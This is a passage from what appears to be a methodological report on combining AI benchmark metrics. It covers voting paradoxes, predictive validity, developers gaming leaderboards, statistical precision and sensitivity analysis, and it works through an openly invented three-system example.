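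If metric 1 instead ranks the systems A, C, B and the other two rank them C, B, A, the rule must put A above C because of that commitment, and C above B because all three metrics do. It must therefore put A above B, even though metrics 2 and 3 both put B above A. Metric 1 alone now determines a second comparison, and repeating the argument for the other pairs shows that it is a dictator.

The theorem covers only rules that use rankings alone. Adding new systems such as D and E does not affect an average of scores whose reference points are fixed in advance. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains that knowing the strength of each voter's preferences avoids the problem only if those strengths can be compared between voters. In a benchmark, where the metrics are the voters, this means someone has to decide how many finished tasks make up for one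 incident, a decision that voting was supposed to make unnecessary. Ranking each system by its median grade, such as "good" or "poor", also meets Arrow's conditions when the number of metrics is odd, but only if "good" means the same on every metric.

Arrow also assumed that any pattern of ballots could occur. The philosopher Susan Hurley objected that a criterion, unlike a person, can rank the same alternatives in only one way. Her objection is fair if an evaluator ranks three systems once. But an evaluator who applies the same rule to every new batch of systems gets new ballots each time, so it matters how often the problematic patterns occur.

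### Cycles and reversals in real results

Gordienko and colleagues looked for such patterns in results on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. They found this cycle in formal logic:

| Model | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Answer length (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

Higher accuracy, lower times and shorter answers are better. GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. Voting discards the size of each difference. GPT-4 is 25 percentage points more accurate than GPT-3.5, but it loses because it is 0.08 seconds slower and its answers are, on average, a fraction of a letter longer.

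Majority voting produced at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects. This count makes cycles seem more common than they were, because the researchers searched every trio of models across 20 sets of three metrics, and one cycle was enough to count a subject. They also tested 198,702 combinations of a subject, a set of models and a set of metrics. Majority voting gave a consistent ranking in 93.7% of them, compared with 66.6% for random ballots. Consistent rankings were less common in larger groups of models. With three metrics, the share fell from 98.3% for three models to 80.0% for nine.

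Ranking models by their average rank can't produce a cycle, but adding a model can reverse the order of two others. For each subject, Gordienko and colleagues took the 15 most accurate models, averaged their ranks on accuracy, time and length, and then added one more model. In 44 of the 57 subjects, at least one of the 105 pairs among the original 15 changed order. In high-school world history, the added model was a version of Llama 2 that was less accurate than all 15. It was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, and adding it moved Claude from third place to fifth, behind GPT-3.5.

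### When majority voting works

Some patterns of ballots rule out cycles. Rankings are single-peaked if the systems can be arranged in a line so that each metric's ranking has one peak and falls with distance from it in either direction. For example, if the line runs from small models to large ones, speed may peak at the small end and accuracy near the large end. The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that pairwise majority voting always produces a ranking without cycles if the ballots are single-peaked and the number of ballots, here one per metric, is odd.

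With three systems, the condition means that one of them never comes last. In the formal logic example each model comes last once, so the condition fails. In the running example B never comes last, so the ballots are single-peaked along the line A, B, C. But Black's guarantee needs an odd number of metrics, and there are four. C ties with A and A ties with B, yet B beats C, so the results don't form a consistent ranking even if ties are allowed.

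A fifth ballot would break the ties, but whoever supplies it picks the winner. A wins if the fifth ballot is A, B, C, and B wins if it is C, B, A. Removing the trust ballot instead of adding a fifth gives the order B, C, A.

On MMLU, single-peaked ballots were common only when the metrics were much alike:

| Metrics | Single-peaked | Consistent majority ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Three measures of accuracy | 99.98% | 100% |
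| Two of accuracy, one of efficiency | 82.4% | 99.9% |
| One of accuracy, two of efficiency | 39.8% | 80.8% |

The four accuracy measures differ only in how strictly they match an answer to the key. The second row is therefore less impressive than it looks. Its ranking is consistent mainly because two nearly identical accuracy measures will outvote the efficiency measure on almost every pair.

Results for more varied metrics were worse. In a comparison of seven standard machine-learning methods by accuracy, training time and prediction time, none of the 80 datasets had single-peaked ballots. Single-peaked ballots are sufficient but not necessary for a consistent ranking, and majority voting still gave a full ranking on 40 of the datasets. On another 21, one method beat all the others, but the rest of the ranking was inconsistent.

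A consistent ranking may still be fragile, because a tiny change in a score can flip a vote. On MMLU, Gordienko and colleagues checked the effect of changing each model's running time by up to 5%. Among the cases with a consistent ranking by accuracy, time and length, such changes could alter the winner in about 8% and the full order in about 19%.

### Diverse tasks or stable rankings

That study was partly a reply to the more pessimistic *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024), which treated each task in a benchmark as a voter and measured diversity and sensitivity. Diversity is how much the tasks disagree about the ranking of the models. Sensitivity is how far the overall ranking can move after a change that should be irrelevant.

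For 11 benchmarks that rank models by win rate, Zhang and Hardt tested the effect of adding weaker models. They started with the top fifth of the models and used an algorithm to choose which others to add to disturb the order most. For seven benchmarks that average scores, they simulated replacing some of the correct answers in a task with random ones. This shrinks the gaps between models on that task but keeps their order, so it affects the ranking in the same way as giving the task less weight. The seven results therefore show how far a ranking can move under the most disruptive weights.

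More diverse benchmarks were more sensitive, with a correlation of 0.96 for those that average scores and 0.61 for those that use win rates. The worst change reversed the order of 12% of model pairs on SuperGLUE, a set of similar language tasks, and 54% on the more varied Open LLM Leaderboard.

Part of this trade-off is true by definition, since changing the weights can't alter the order if all the tasks agree. It is more informative that real benchmarks did no better than a straight line between a benchmark that repeats one task and a benchmark of random scores. The figures are worst cases, and some come from very short rankings. Seven of the 11 win-rate benchmarks had only 26 models, so the top fifth was about five models. Still, the finding is a problem for composites like the one in the running example, because the more the metrics differ, the more reason there is to include them all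 and the less stable the ranking will be.

Later work shows that a ranking's stability depends on the kind of interference. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many of a benchmark's tasks a developer would have to train a model on to rank it first. On BIG-Bench Hard, which has 24 tasks, the median was 22 under mean win rate and 13 under a plain average. But mean win rate is easier to disturb by adding models. Rofin and colleagues took two random systems from GLUE, another set of language tasks, and added the other 28 one at a time. The order of the first two changed about eight times on average under the Borda count and never under a plain average.

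### Ranking only what every metric agrees on

An evaluator can also give up on a complete ranking and use a partial order, which ranks two systems only when one dominates the other. System X dominates system Y if it is at least as good on every metric and better on at least one. In the running example, B dominates D and A dominates E, but none of A, B and C dominates another.

Dominance is the safest conclusion to draw from a multi-metric evaluation, because no choice of positive weights can overturn it in a weighted average. Checking for dominance also exposes mistakes, such as the high total ReAct-GPT-o3 received under Mehta's weights even though Domain-Tuned dominates it.

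The drawback is that any single metric can prevent one system from dominating another. If a fifth metric put D slightly ahead of B, B would no longer dominate D, however trivial the metric. More metrics therefore leave more pairs unranked. If metrics were unrelated, the chance that one of two systems dominates the other would be 2^(1 − n) for n metrics, which is 12.5% for four metrics and 0.2% for ten. Measurement error can also leave a pair unranked. B leads D by only one point on temporal reasoning, so changing a few questions could remove B's dominance.

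The partial order shows that the choice between A, B and C depends on what the buyer values, but it doesn't help the buyer choose. It works better as a first step that removes D and E, leaving three systems to compare.

When no system beats all the others by majority, Gordienko and colleagues suggest shortlisting the smallest group whose members each beat every system outside it. This shortlist left out at least one method on 18 of the 19 datasets where the machine-learning methods had no overall winner. To choose within the group, they recommend following the application's priorities, such as accuracy. This is sensible, but it brings back the judgement about importance that voting was meant to avoid.

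### One metric, one vote

Voting doesn't avoid that judgement, because the choice of metrics determines how many votes each quality gets. The earlier count of safety events in the running example included policy violations and near misses, and C did best on both, followed by A and then B. If the evaluator adds these two metrics to the original four, the average ranks become 1.83 for C, 2.0 for A and 2.17 for B. C now wins and B drops from first to last, because safety has three of the six votes instead of one of four.

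Rofin and colleagues offer a partial remedy: sort the metrics that act as voters into groups and give every group the same total vote. Somebody still has to choose the groups, and that choice affects the weights. If policy violations, near misses and incidents form one group, safety has a quarter of the vote, but if each is its own group, safety has half. Gordienko and colleagues let evaluators give a metric more weight by counting its ballot several times, so counting every ballot once is the same as giving every metric a weight of one.

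Average rank also determines how much a gain on one metric counts against a loss on another, but this is harder to see than in a weighted average, where a buyer who disagrees with a published weight can change it. Among the original three systems, A's lead of 10 percentage points over B in task completion is worth one place. B's lead of one incident per 1,000 over C is also worth one place, although a difference that small could easily be due to chance. Adding System E makes A's same 10-point lead worth two places, even though the evaluator never decided to double its value.

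## Do composite scores predict performance outside the tests?

A composite score has predictive validity if it forecasts an outcome that isn't part of the score. A company that buys System B for its high total expects B to do better work than A or C, but it can't tell from the total whether B will. To find out, someone has to score many systems and then record a separate outcome, such as how much time each one saves its users or how many incidents it causes.

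### How a prediction can look better than it is

A composite score may correlate with an outcome because the two share inputs. The average of four unrelated metrics with equal variance has a correlation of 0.5 with each of them (1/√k for k metrics), because each metric makes up a quarter of the average. A composite that includes trust ratings will therefore seem to predict trust ratings.

Many studies also cover few systems. With 11 systems, an observed correlation of 0.5 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.14 to 0.85.

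A strong correlation across several generations of models may also shrink among current rivals, because they differ much less from one another. If r is the correlation in the whole sample, and the rivals' composite scores have only a fraction u of the whole sample's spread, the correlation among the rivals is roughly

ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

If composite scores correlate with outside performance at r = 0.8 across all systems, but the standard deviation of scores among current rivals is a quarter as large (u = 0.25), the correlation among those rivals is only 0.32. This calculation assumes a straight-line relationship with the same scatter everywhere. Buyers usually choose among current rivals, so they need the lower figure.

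### Popularity, office tasks and unseen tests

In *AgentPulse*, Gao, Wang and Yu (2026) scored 50 AI agents on benchmark results (35% of the total), adoption (25%), sentiment on social media and forums (20%) and the health of the software project (20%). To test whether such a score can predict adoption, they dropped the adoption and project factors, which use data from the code-sharing site GitHub, and looked at the 35 agents with public code there. Benchmarks and sentiment together had a rank correlation of 0.52 with each project's number of GitHub stars from users, 0.49 with the number of questions about it on the forum Stack Overflow, and 0.44 with installations in the code editor VS Code.

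However, the outcomes partly overlap with the inputs. AgentPulse counts Stack Overflow questions among its own signals, and some of its sentiment data comes from Stack Overflow and GitHub discussions. Only 11 of the 35 agents had any VS Code installations, and stars measure popularity, which only loosely indicates usefulness. The choice of agents also seems to matter, since across all 50 the adoption factor correlated at only 0.05 with benchmark results and −0.29 with sentiment.

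*Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (Roig, 2025) compares version 3 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index with KAMI, a set of 19 routine tasks such as searching text files and counting orders in a database. A program generated 30 versions of each task with fresh data, and most models attempted the full set eight times. Roig concludes that the index does not reliably predict performance on such tasks. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku ranked second to last of 24 models on the index (where its score was an estimate) but second on KAMI. Llama 3.1 70B also did far better on KAMI than on the index.

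Roig gives no correlation, but the published scores imply a rank correlation of about 0.56, which is stronger than that conclusion suggests. Excluding Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B would raise it to 0.86. Two models can therefore make a large difference in a sample of 24, although excluding them after seeing the results is not a valid way to test an index. KAMI is also a benchmark, built by Roig's employer, so the study measures how far two sets of tests agree and provides little evidence about business results.

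Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, measured how few questions it takes to predict a model's results on other tests. Their dataset, WILD, contains the answers of 65 models to 109,564 questions from 163 tasks. They fitted an item response model with one general ability and three narrower ones to 55 of the models. For each of the other ten, they picked 16 questions one at a time, basing each choice on the model's earlier answers. They then used its answers to predict its accuracy on 112 tasks that had supplied none of the questions. The average error was under 7 percentage points with 16 questions and under 6 with 128.

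This result is impressive for inexpensive screening, but less useful for choosing between models that differ by less than 7 points. The test conditions were also favourable. Krumdick and colleagues split the models at random rather than predicting a new generation from an older one, and they left reasoning models out of the main analysis. The 163 tasks came from only 27 benchmarks, so the questions used to predict a held-out task could come from other subjects in the same exam.

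Prediction was much weaker in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, where Gevers and Daelemans (2026) chose the outcomes for their content. They tested 23 open models on four well-known benchmarks of common sense and eight tasks that should require it, such as recognising an indirect request. The benchmarks consistently predicted only two of the tasks, one about characters' false beliefs and one about physical events in stories. A model's rank on a benchmark differed from its rank on a task by six places on average, compared with nearly eight for two random rankings.

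When Gevers and Daelemans controlled for model size, model family and results on unrelated tests, no correlation remained statistically significant. That doesn't rule out a real effect, because the study included only 23 models and several tasks had 100 questions or fewer. They also tried revised versions of the four benchmarks, with questions filtered or reworded to fix known faults, but these predicted no better than the originals.

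### Does a composite beat its best component?

Averaging helps if every component predicts the outcome a little. If k components vary equally and have a mean correlation of v with the outcome and r with one another, then

correlation of their average with the outcome = v√k / √(1 + (k − 1)r)

If four uncorrelated metrics each have a correlation of 0.4 with the outcome, their average has a correlation of 0.8 with it. But if one metric has a correlation of 0.6 and the other three have none, the average has a correlation of only 0.3, half that of the best metric alone.

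Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences*, compared several ways to predict which models people would prefer. In place of real users they used reward models, which developers train to predict people's preferences. These are the rank correlations that three of the methods achieved for models with at least 70 billion parameters:

| Predictor | Helpfulness, first reward model | Helpfulness, second reward model | Honesty, first reward model |
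|---|---|---|---|
| Plain total of five benchmarks | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Best single task of 52 | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.54 |
| Total with each question weighted to fit the outcome | 0.71 | 0.33 | 0.71 |

The best single task beat the plain total in every column. The fitted weights, which came from smaller models, did best, but for the second reward model they hardly improved on the best single task. Fitting weights also requires data on the outcome. Gutierrez and colleagues needed about 1,000 models and 5,000 questions, although 20 models would have been enough if they had known which to pick.

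A buyer without outcome data can't tell which component will predict best and may pick a bad one, so a composite is the safer choice, even if some component would have done better. In Roig's data, 18 models have scores on both the Artificial Analysis index and one of its ten components, the telecom part of τ²-bench. The index's rank correlation with the KAMI tasks was 0.58, and the component's was 0.06.

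### Productivity and harm

Stars, reward models and other benchmarks are indirect measures of how well a system performs in real use. METR's merge study came closer to real work because software maintainers judged the patches, but it checked only one benchmark. None of these studies tested scores against hours saved, money earned or incidents.

Whether a composite predicts performance outside the tests matters most for safety. Checking a safety composite against actual harm would require incident rates for many deployed systems. Public incident databases can't provide these rates because they don't record how much each system is used. Companies have those usage records, but even with them, comparing low incident rates can take tens of thousands of tasks per system. Some safety composites may well fail such a check, because safety benchmarks with the same label often rank models in unrelated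 orders. Unless its makers can show the results of such a check, a safety composite describes only behaviour on tests, and buyers shouldn't treat it as a forecast of harm.

### What happens when developers aim at the score

Even a composite that predicts well may stop doing so once developers try to raise it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. In the running example, B scores 0.70 and A scores 0.65 on the composite with fixed references. A's developer could put A ahead either by cutting incidents from 8 to 5 per 1,000 tasks or by raising the trust rating from 5.6 to 6.1. A more flattering tone might be enough to raise the trust rating, but it wouldn't prevent any incidents.

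Developers can also choose which results to publish. If a system is equally good on every test and its results differ only by chance, publishing only the better half of them overstates its average by about 0.8 standard deviations. An index avoids this if its operator runs a fixed list of tests on every model.

Training on the test questions is a crude way to raise a score, but practice on similar tasks can also raise it. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) gave models the same preparation before testing them. Each model practised on one question with a known answer, then on the benchmark's questions without the answers. In the second stage, it earned a reward each time its answer matched the one it gave most often across repeated attempts.

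Several developers had tuned a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, for reasoning, and in published results their versions scored 27 points higher on average than the original. After Wang and Heckel's preparation the gap almost disappeared, although a version trained on the output of the stronger DeepSeek-R1 kept a lead. In a wider group of models, the preparation also made the rankings on two mathematics tests, GSM8K and MathQA, agree much more closely. Models did almost as well on the half of one benchmark that they hadn't practised on, so memorising the questions does not explain the gains.

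Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains in reasoning come from familiarity with the task. A buyer might still prefer a tuned version because it works well without further training, but its lead on the benchmark poorly predicts its performance on tasks that look different.

Training for one benchmark can lower scores on others. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), researchers selected a model's training text to match particular benchmarks. When they targeted one of ten benchmarks, the model did best, or tied for best, on that one. Targeting Winogrande, a test of language understanding, lowered the score on MMLU. When they targeted all ten, the model ranked between first and fourth on each.

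### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard based on user votes. A user enters a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models. It found that a few companies could test many variants privately and publish only the best. Meta tested 27 variants in the run-up to Llama 4's release.

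Those companies also received more Arena data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each got about a fifth of the total, while 83 open-weight models together got under a third. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training data from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test with similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

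LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that every company may test variants and that fresh votes soon remove any selection bias. For companies that had tested more than ten models in parallel, it promised to mark a released model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes. According to The Decoder, LMArena also denied that submitting many variants automatically gives an advantage.

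The operators are right that new votes will correct for luck. If 27 variants are equally good and each rating has a standard error of 10 points, the highest rating will be about 20 points too high on average, until new votes bring it down. But new votes can't correct for a variant that really pleases voters more without being any better at their work. This is a realistic worry. The first version of Llama 4 Maverick on the leaderboard was one that Meta had customised to appeal to voters, as LMArena acknowledged in a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025). LMArena said that Meta should have made this clearer, and added the public version.

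Willison also objects that the withheld scores would have helped outsiders judge how well a company builds models. Singh and colleagues propose publishing every score permanently and capping the number of variants tested at once, for example at three. Publishing every score would take little effort and would show readers how many attempts lay behind a high rating.

### The Benchmark Health Index

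Benchmarks also separate models less well as the models improve. *Benchmark Health Index* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rated 158 benchmarks using scores from the technical reports of 117 models. The index gives roughly equal weight to how well a benchmark separates models, how much room for improvement remains, and how many capable models have results reported for it. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, came first with 0.68, and GSM8K came 140th with 0.22.

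The index is itself a composite, so it has the usual problem that a high score on one component can offset a low score on another. AIME 2025 scored only 0.12 for remaining room but still ranked 16th, largely because developers had reported results on it for 61 of the 117 models. The data also comes from developers' own reports, so their choices about what to publish affect the ratings.

To check the index, Zhu and colleagues applied it to seven benchmarks widely considered worn out and five still in active use. The first group averaged 0.23 and the second 0.61. But they had chosen the groups partly for ceiling effects and presence in recent reports, which the index also measures. They call the result face validity, meaning that it looks plausible. No part of the index measures whether a benchmark predicts anything, so a difficult, popular test of useless trivia could get a high rating.

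### What the defences cost

Keeping test questions private makes them harder to train on, but it also stops outsiders from finding mistakes in them. OpenAI's reviewers found the unfair tests in SWE-bench Verified by reading them. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examines the risks of relying on evaluators who hide all or part of their process. Private questions can also leak, because testing a closed model usually means sending them to its developer's servers.

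Roig's method is a good compromise for some tasks. Anyone can read the KAMI templates, but the fresh data makes memorised answers useless. Developers can still practise on the same kinds of task.

Replacing component tests that no longer separate strong models lets a composite score distinguish those models again, but it breaks comparisons over time. For example, the new tests in version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index may explain much of the sudden increase in the gap between the best open-weight model and the leading model. The operator of an index can measure this effect by running the same models on the old and new versions, but this costs money and becomes impossible once developers withdraw the older models.

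### Are composites harder to game than single tests?

A composite limits what a developer can gain from any one test. If a component has a weight of 5%, raising its score by 20 points adds only 1 point to the total. On BIG-Bench Hard, a developer typically has to train a model on 13 of the 24 tasks to put it first under a plain average.

But the leader's margin was also 1 point when version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index appeared. Manipulating a composite is therefore unlikely to turn a weak model into a leader, but it can much more easily change the order of the top few. A published total can also hide the manipulation, because readers who see only that number can't tell that one component rose much faster than the rest.

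Training for many different tests may genuinely improve a model. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* reports that selecting training text to match a varied set of benchmarks raised the average score on its ten main benchmarks, which were not in that set, from 56.0 to 60.9. The more varied the tests in a composite, the more the work of gaming it resembles the work of building a better model. A composite of ten multiple-choice tests would be much less protected against gaming, because practice with the format could raise all ten scores.

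## How should a multi-metric evaluation be designed and reported?

Any of the three invented systems can rank first, depending on the scales, weights and voting rules used. An evaluator who chooses these after seeing the results can therefore pick the winner, perhaps without meaning to. Evaluators can best guard against this by making the choices in a fixed order, before the tests where possible, and publishing them.

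The standard guide in other fields is the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre for indices that rank countries. Its ten steps are to develop a theoretical framework, select data, fill in missing values, study how the indicators correlate, normalise them, weight and aggregate them, test the composite's robustness, go back to the underlying data, look for links to other variables, and present the result.

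AI evaluators need to change this sequence in places. They can run a missing test or repeat a noisy one, so they need to estimate missing values less often. In the handbook, builders explore the data before choosing weights. With only a few systems, this would show the evaluator which systems each choice of weights favors, so it is safer to explore the results of older systems. The ten steps also include no gates.

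Developers can also train their models on the tests. The checklist by Bean and colleagues therefore includes contamination checks and held-out questions. It also includes an analysis of typical errors, but it is designed for single benchmarks and offers little guidance on combining several. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document from an international network of government AI institutes, does not cover interpreting results or evaluating agents.

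### Eight steps for the running example

Suppose a travel company wants to use one of the three systems to book its customers' trips. It sets the rules in steps 1 to 6 before the tests, then applies them to the results below.

1. Name the decision. The company will choose one system, and a 5-point difference in task completion would matter to it. By the sample-size formula used earlier for incidents, telling 80% from 75% takes about 1,090 tasks per system, so the company plans about 1,000. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, likewise starts from an organisation's objectives.
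2. Define the constructs. Temporal reasoning here means the five abilities listed earlier, with 100 questions on each.
3. Choose metrics and denominators. The amount of work is fixed, so the company divides incidents by tasks. A's rate is 8/1,000.
4. Fix the gates. The 95% upper limit on the incident rate must be below 10 per 1,000. A fails with a limit of 14, while B (4.7) and C (6.3) pass.
5. Decide whether a composite is needed. It isn't if only one system passes the gates or if one dominates the rest. Here two remain. B completes 10 percentage points more tasks than C and causes one fewer incident per 1,000, but C is 13 points more accurate on time. B's overall lead, in points of task completion, is 10 + x − 13t, where x is the value of avoiding one incident per 1,000 tasks and t is the value of one point of temporal accuracy.
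6. Choose the scale and weights. Each weight should be proportional to the value of one raw unit times the range between the two reference points. The company considers one incident as bad as 40 unfinished bookings, so x is 4, and it sets t at 1. With the reference points used earlier, the products are 1 × 40 for completion, 4 × 10 for incidents and 1 × 40 for temporal accuracy, which gives equal weights. The company leaves trust out of the total.
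7. Test robustness. With x = 4 and t = 1, B leads by 10 + 4 − 13 = 1 point. If an incident were only as bad as 29 unfinished bookings, C would lead.
8. Publish the rules, the results and anything that changed along the way.

The formula in step 5 may also count temporal skill twice. A system that misunderstands dates will fail some bookings, so its completion score already reflects part of that skill. If the company set t below about 0.77 to correct for this, B would beat C however little the company cared about incidents.

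### One number or a profile?

The OECD handbook describes a long dispute over whether to publish a composite score at all. "Aggregators" think a summary number captures something real and gets the attention of journalists and policymakers. "Non-aggregators" would publish only the separate indicators because they consider the weights arbitrary. The handbook doesn't try to settle the dispute. It says composites make progress easier to follow and promote accountability, but can hide serious failings and invite simplistic conclusions.

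There is little direct evidence on which format readers understand better. The OECD writes that users often misinterpret composites because they can't see how they were built, but this is a general observation, not an experimental result. A proper test would give two groups of buyers the same results in different formats and count how many in each group chose a system that another system dominates.

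An overall score should be reported alongside its component scores. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, which tests how AI behaviour affects people, found a spread of 38.6 points across ten models in how well they avoided harmful behaviour, but only 15.9 points in how often they showed helpful behaviour. The models' ranking therefore changed with the weights given to the component scores. For this reason, the project publishes a "nutrition label" with an overall letter grade above 14 separate grades.

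Reporting an overall grade alongside separate grades can still confuse readers. A sample label on MIT Media Lab's website *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans* gives a model a C overall, although its separate grades are seven Bs and seven C+s. No weighted average of those grades could be a C. Either the overall grade uses other components or another grading scale, or the sample is only a mock-up, but readers can't tell which from the label.

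If a report leaves out the total, many readers will still rank the systems by averaging the columns or counting which system wins most of them, and both methods imply weights that nobody chose. A total with stated weights is better, provided readers can break it down into its component scores. *Branching Out* (2025) proposes measurement trees for this purpose, in which each node summarises the nodes below it and a reader can trace a total back to the original evidence. NIST used such trees in its ARIA 0.1 pilot, but has left weighting and the treatment of uncertainty for later work.

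The profile matters more for a purchase like the travel company's, because the buyer has particular needs. A total is more useful to someone who follows many systems over time and wants to know when to look more closely.

### How precise are the scores?

The basic measure of precision is the standard error, which is roughly how far a score would typically move if the evaluator drew a new set of similar tasks. For a success rate p on n independent tasks, each tried once,

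standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

B's 80% on 1,000 tasks has a standard error of 1.3 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 77.5% to 82.5%.

Related tasks give less information than independent ones. If tasks come in groups of m and results within a group have a correlation of ρ, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + (m − 1)ρ). If the 1,000 bookings were 100 basic trips with ten variations each, and ρ were 0.2, B's standard error would rise to 2.1 points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) found larger effects in real tests. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, allowing for the groups raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On a mathematics test that repeats 250 problems in several languages, the standard error nearly doubled.

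Such mistakes seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 finding by Messing that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small, which would make the true values 1.7 to 2.5 times the published ones.

The right interval also depends on the claim. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of statistical guidance from February 2026, distinguishes accuracy on the benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider set of questions like them. The second has a wider interval because another sample of questions might have been easier or harder. Two models can therefore differ clearly on the benchmark's questions without differing clearly on the wider set. The travel company cares about future bookings, so it needs the wider interval.

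Chance also enters through the system, which may answer the same question differently each time. *evalci* (2026) notes that one model's scores on two runs can differ by more than the published gap between two models. Running each task K times reduces this noise:

variance of the score = (variance between tasks + variance within tasks / K) / n

In an example by Miller, the tasks' success probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The variance of these probabilities across tasks is 1/12, and the average variance between attempts at the same task is 1/6. Making four attempts at each task instead of one halves the variance of the score, and no number of attempts can cut it by more than two-thirds. Using four times as many tasks would take about the same number of runs and cut the variance by three-quarters, so adding new tasks is better if the evaluator can get them.

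Some evaluators instead turn down the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are. In a true-or-false version of the same example, a temperature of zero makes each answer always right or always wrong. This removes the variance within tasks but triples the variance between them to 1/4. The total variance for a single run is unchanged, and repeated runs can no longer reduce it.

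### Comparing two systems on the same tasks

Two systems tend to find the same tasks hard. A paired comparison uses this by looking only at the tasks where their results differ. If b tasks are solved only by one system and c only by the other, the difference in success rates is (b − c)/n, and

standard error of the difference = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

Suppose B alone completes 140 of the 1,000 bookings and C alone completes 40. B's score is then 10 percentage points higher than C's, with a standard error of 1.3 points. Treating the two scores as independent would give a standard error of 1.9 points.

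Combining pairing with repeated runs can help much more than pairing alone. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives an example using HumanEval, a coding test with 164 problems. For two models that each solve about half the problems, an unpaired comparison of single runs needs a gap of about 11 points to reach significance at the 5% level. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging many runs lowers it to between 2 and 4.

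The precision of a comparison depends on which two systems are compared, so one error bar per system isn't enough for every comparison. Two versions of the same model may succeed and fail on nearly the same tasks, so a small gap between them can be real even if their separate intervals overlap. Miller recommends publishing the differences between systems, along with the standard errors of those differences.

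*GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026) tested models on 70 requests about spreadsheets. Gemini 4 Argon came first with 38.3% and Claude Opus 5.5 second with 30.3%. The standard errors of these scores are at most 5.8 and 5.5 points respectively, so if the scores were independent, the standard error of the 8-point lead could be as large as 8 points. A paired comparison would probably be more precise, but readers can make one only if they have both models' results on every task.

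### The error in a composite

A composite inherits the errors of its components. If those errors are independent,

standard error of the total = √(sum of (weight × standard error / reference range)²)

With 1,000 bookings and 500 temporal questions, this gives 0.77 ± 0.04 for B and 0.76 ± 0.05 for C, where ± gives the standard error. B's lead of 0.01 has a standard error of about 0.06, so the composite scores don't reliably distinguish B from C.

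Incidents supply about three-quarters of the variance in B's total, although they have only a third of the weight, because their rate is estimated from a single incident. The formula is also rough for counts that low. Errors in completion and incidents may not be independent, since both come from the same bookings. An evaluator can account for any dependence by resampling whole bookings many times and recalculating the total each time.

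### Which choices decide the winner?

Standard errors don't cover the evaluator's own choices. Sensitivity analysis does, by recalculating the ranking under many reasonable alternatives. The OECD handbook recommends varying which indicators are included, how missing values are filled, the normalisation, the weights and the method of aggregation. The analyst draws a random set of weights, picks one of the other options, ranks the systems and repeats this thousands of times. The result for each system is

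share of first places = draws in which it ranks first / all draws

The next table shows the shares for the running example before the gate, using an arithmetic mean and treating every possible set of weights as equally likely. With three systems, geometry gives the exact shares without simulation.

| Normalisation (invented data) | Trust left out: A, B, C | Trust included: A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
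| Fixed range | 55%, <1%, 44% | 81%, <1%, 19% |
| Min-max | 20%, 28%, 52% | 42%, 27%, 30% |
| Z-score | 22%, 28%, 50% | 45%, 27%, 28% |
| Distance from references | 18%, 40%, 41% | 41%, 39%, 20% |

Most of A's wins come from including trust or using the fixed range. Including trust roughly doubles A's share of wins under every method except the fixed range, where A was already ahead. The fixed range gives incidents very little weight, and B almost never wins under it. B does best with reference points chosen in advance, which give more weight to a difference of a few incidents.

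Reporting only first places would understate the performance of B, which rarely scores badly on any metric. With the reference points and no trust score, B comes last for only 5% of the weights, compared with 24% for C and 70% for A. A report should therefore give the whole range of ranks.

Once A has failed the gate, B beats C for 57% of the weightings. That share falls to 44% with fixed ranges and rises to 75% with min-max or z-scores. These shares are not probabilities that B is better, because they include weightings that nobody would defend, such as 98% on temporal reasoning. The threshold in step 7 is more useful to the travel company, which can ask its own staff whether an incident is worse than 30 unfinished bookings.

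### A one-page report

The report for the travel company could look like this. The brackets hold 95% intervals, and the trust figures assume 100 raters per system.

| Invented data | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate: upper limit on incidents below 10 per 1,000 | Fail (14) | Pass (4.7) | Pass (6.3) |
| Bookings completed | 90% (88–92) | 80% (78–82) | 70% (67–73) |
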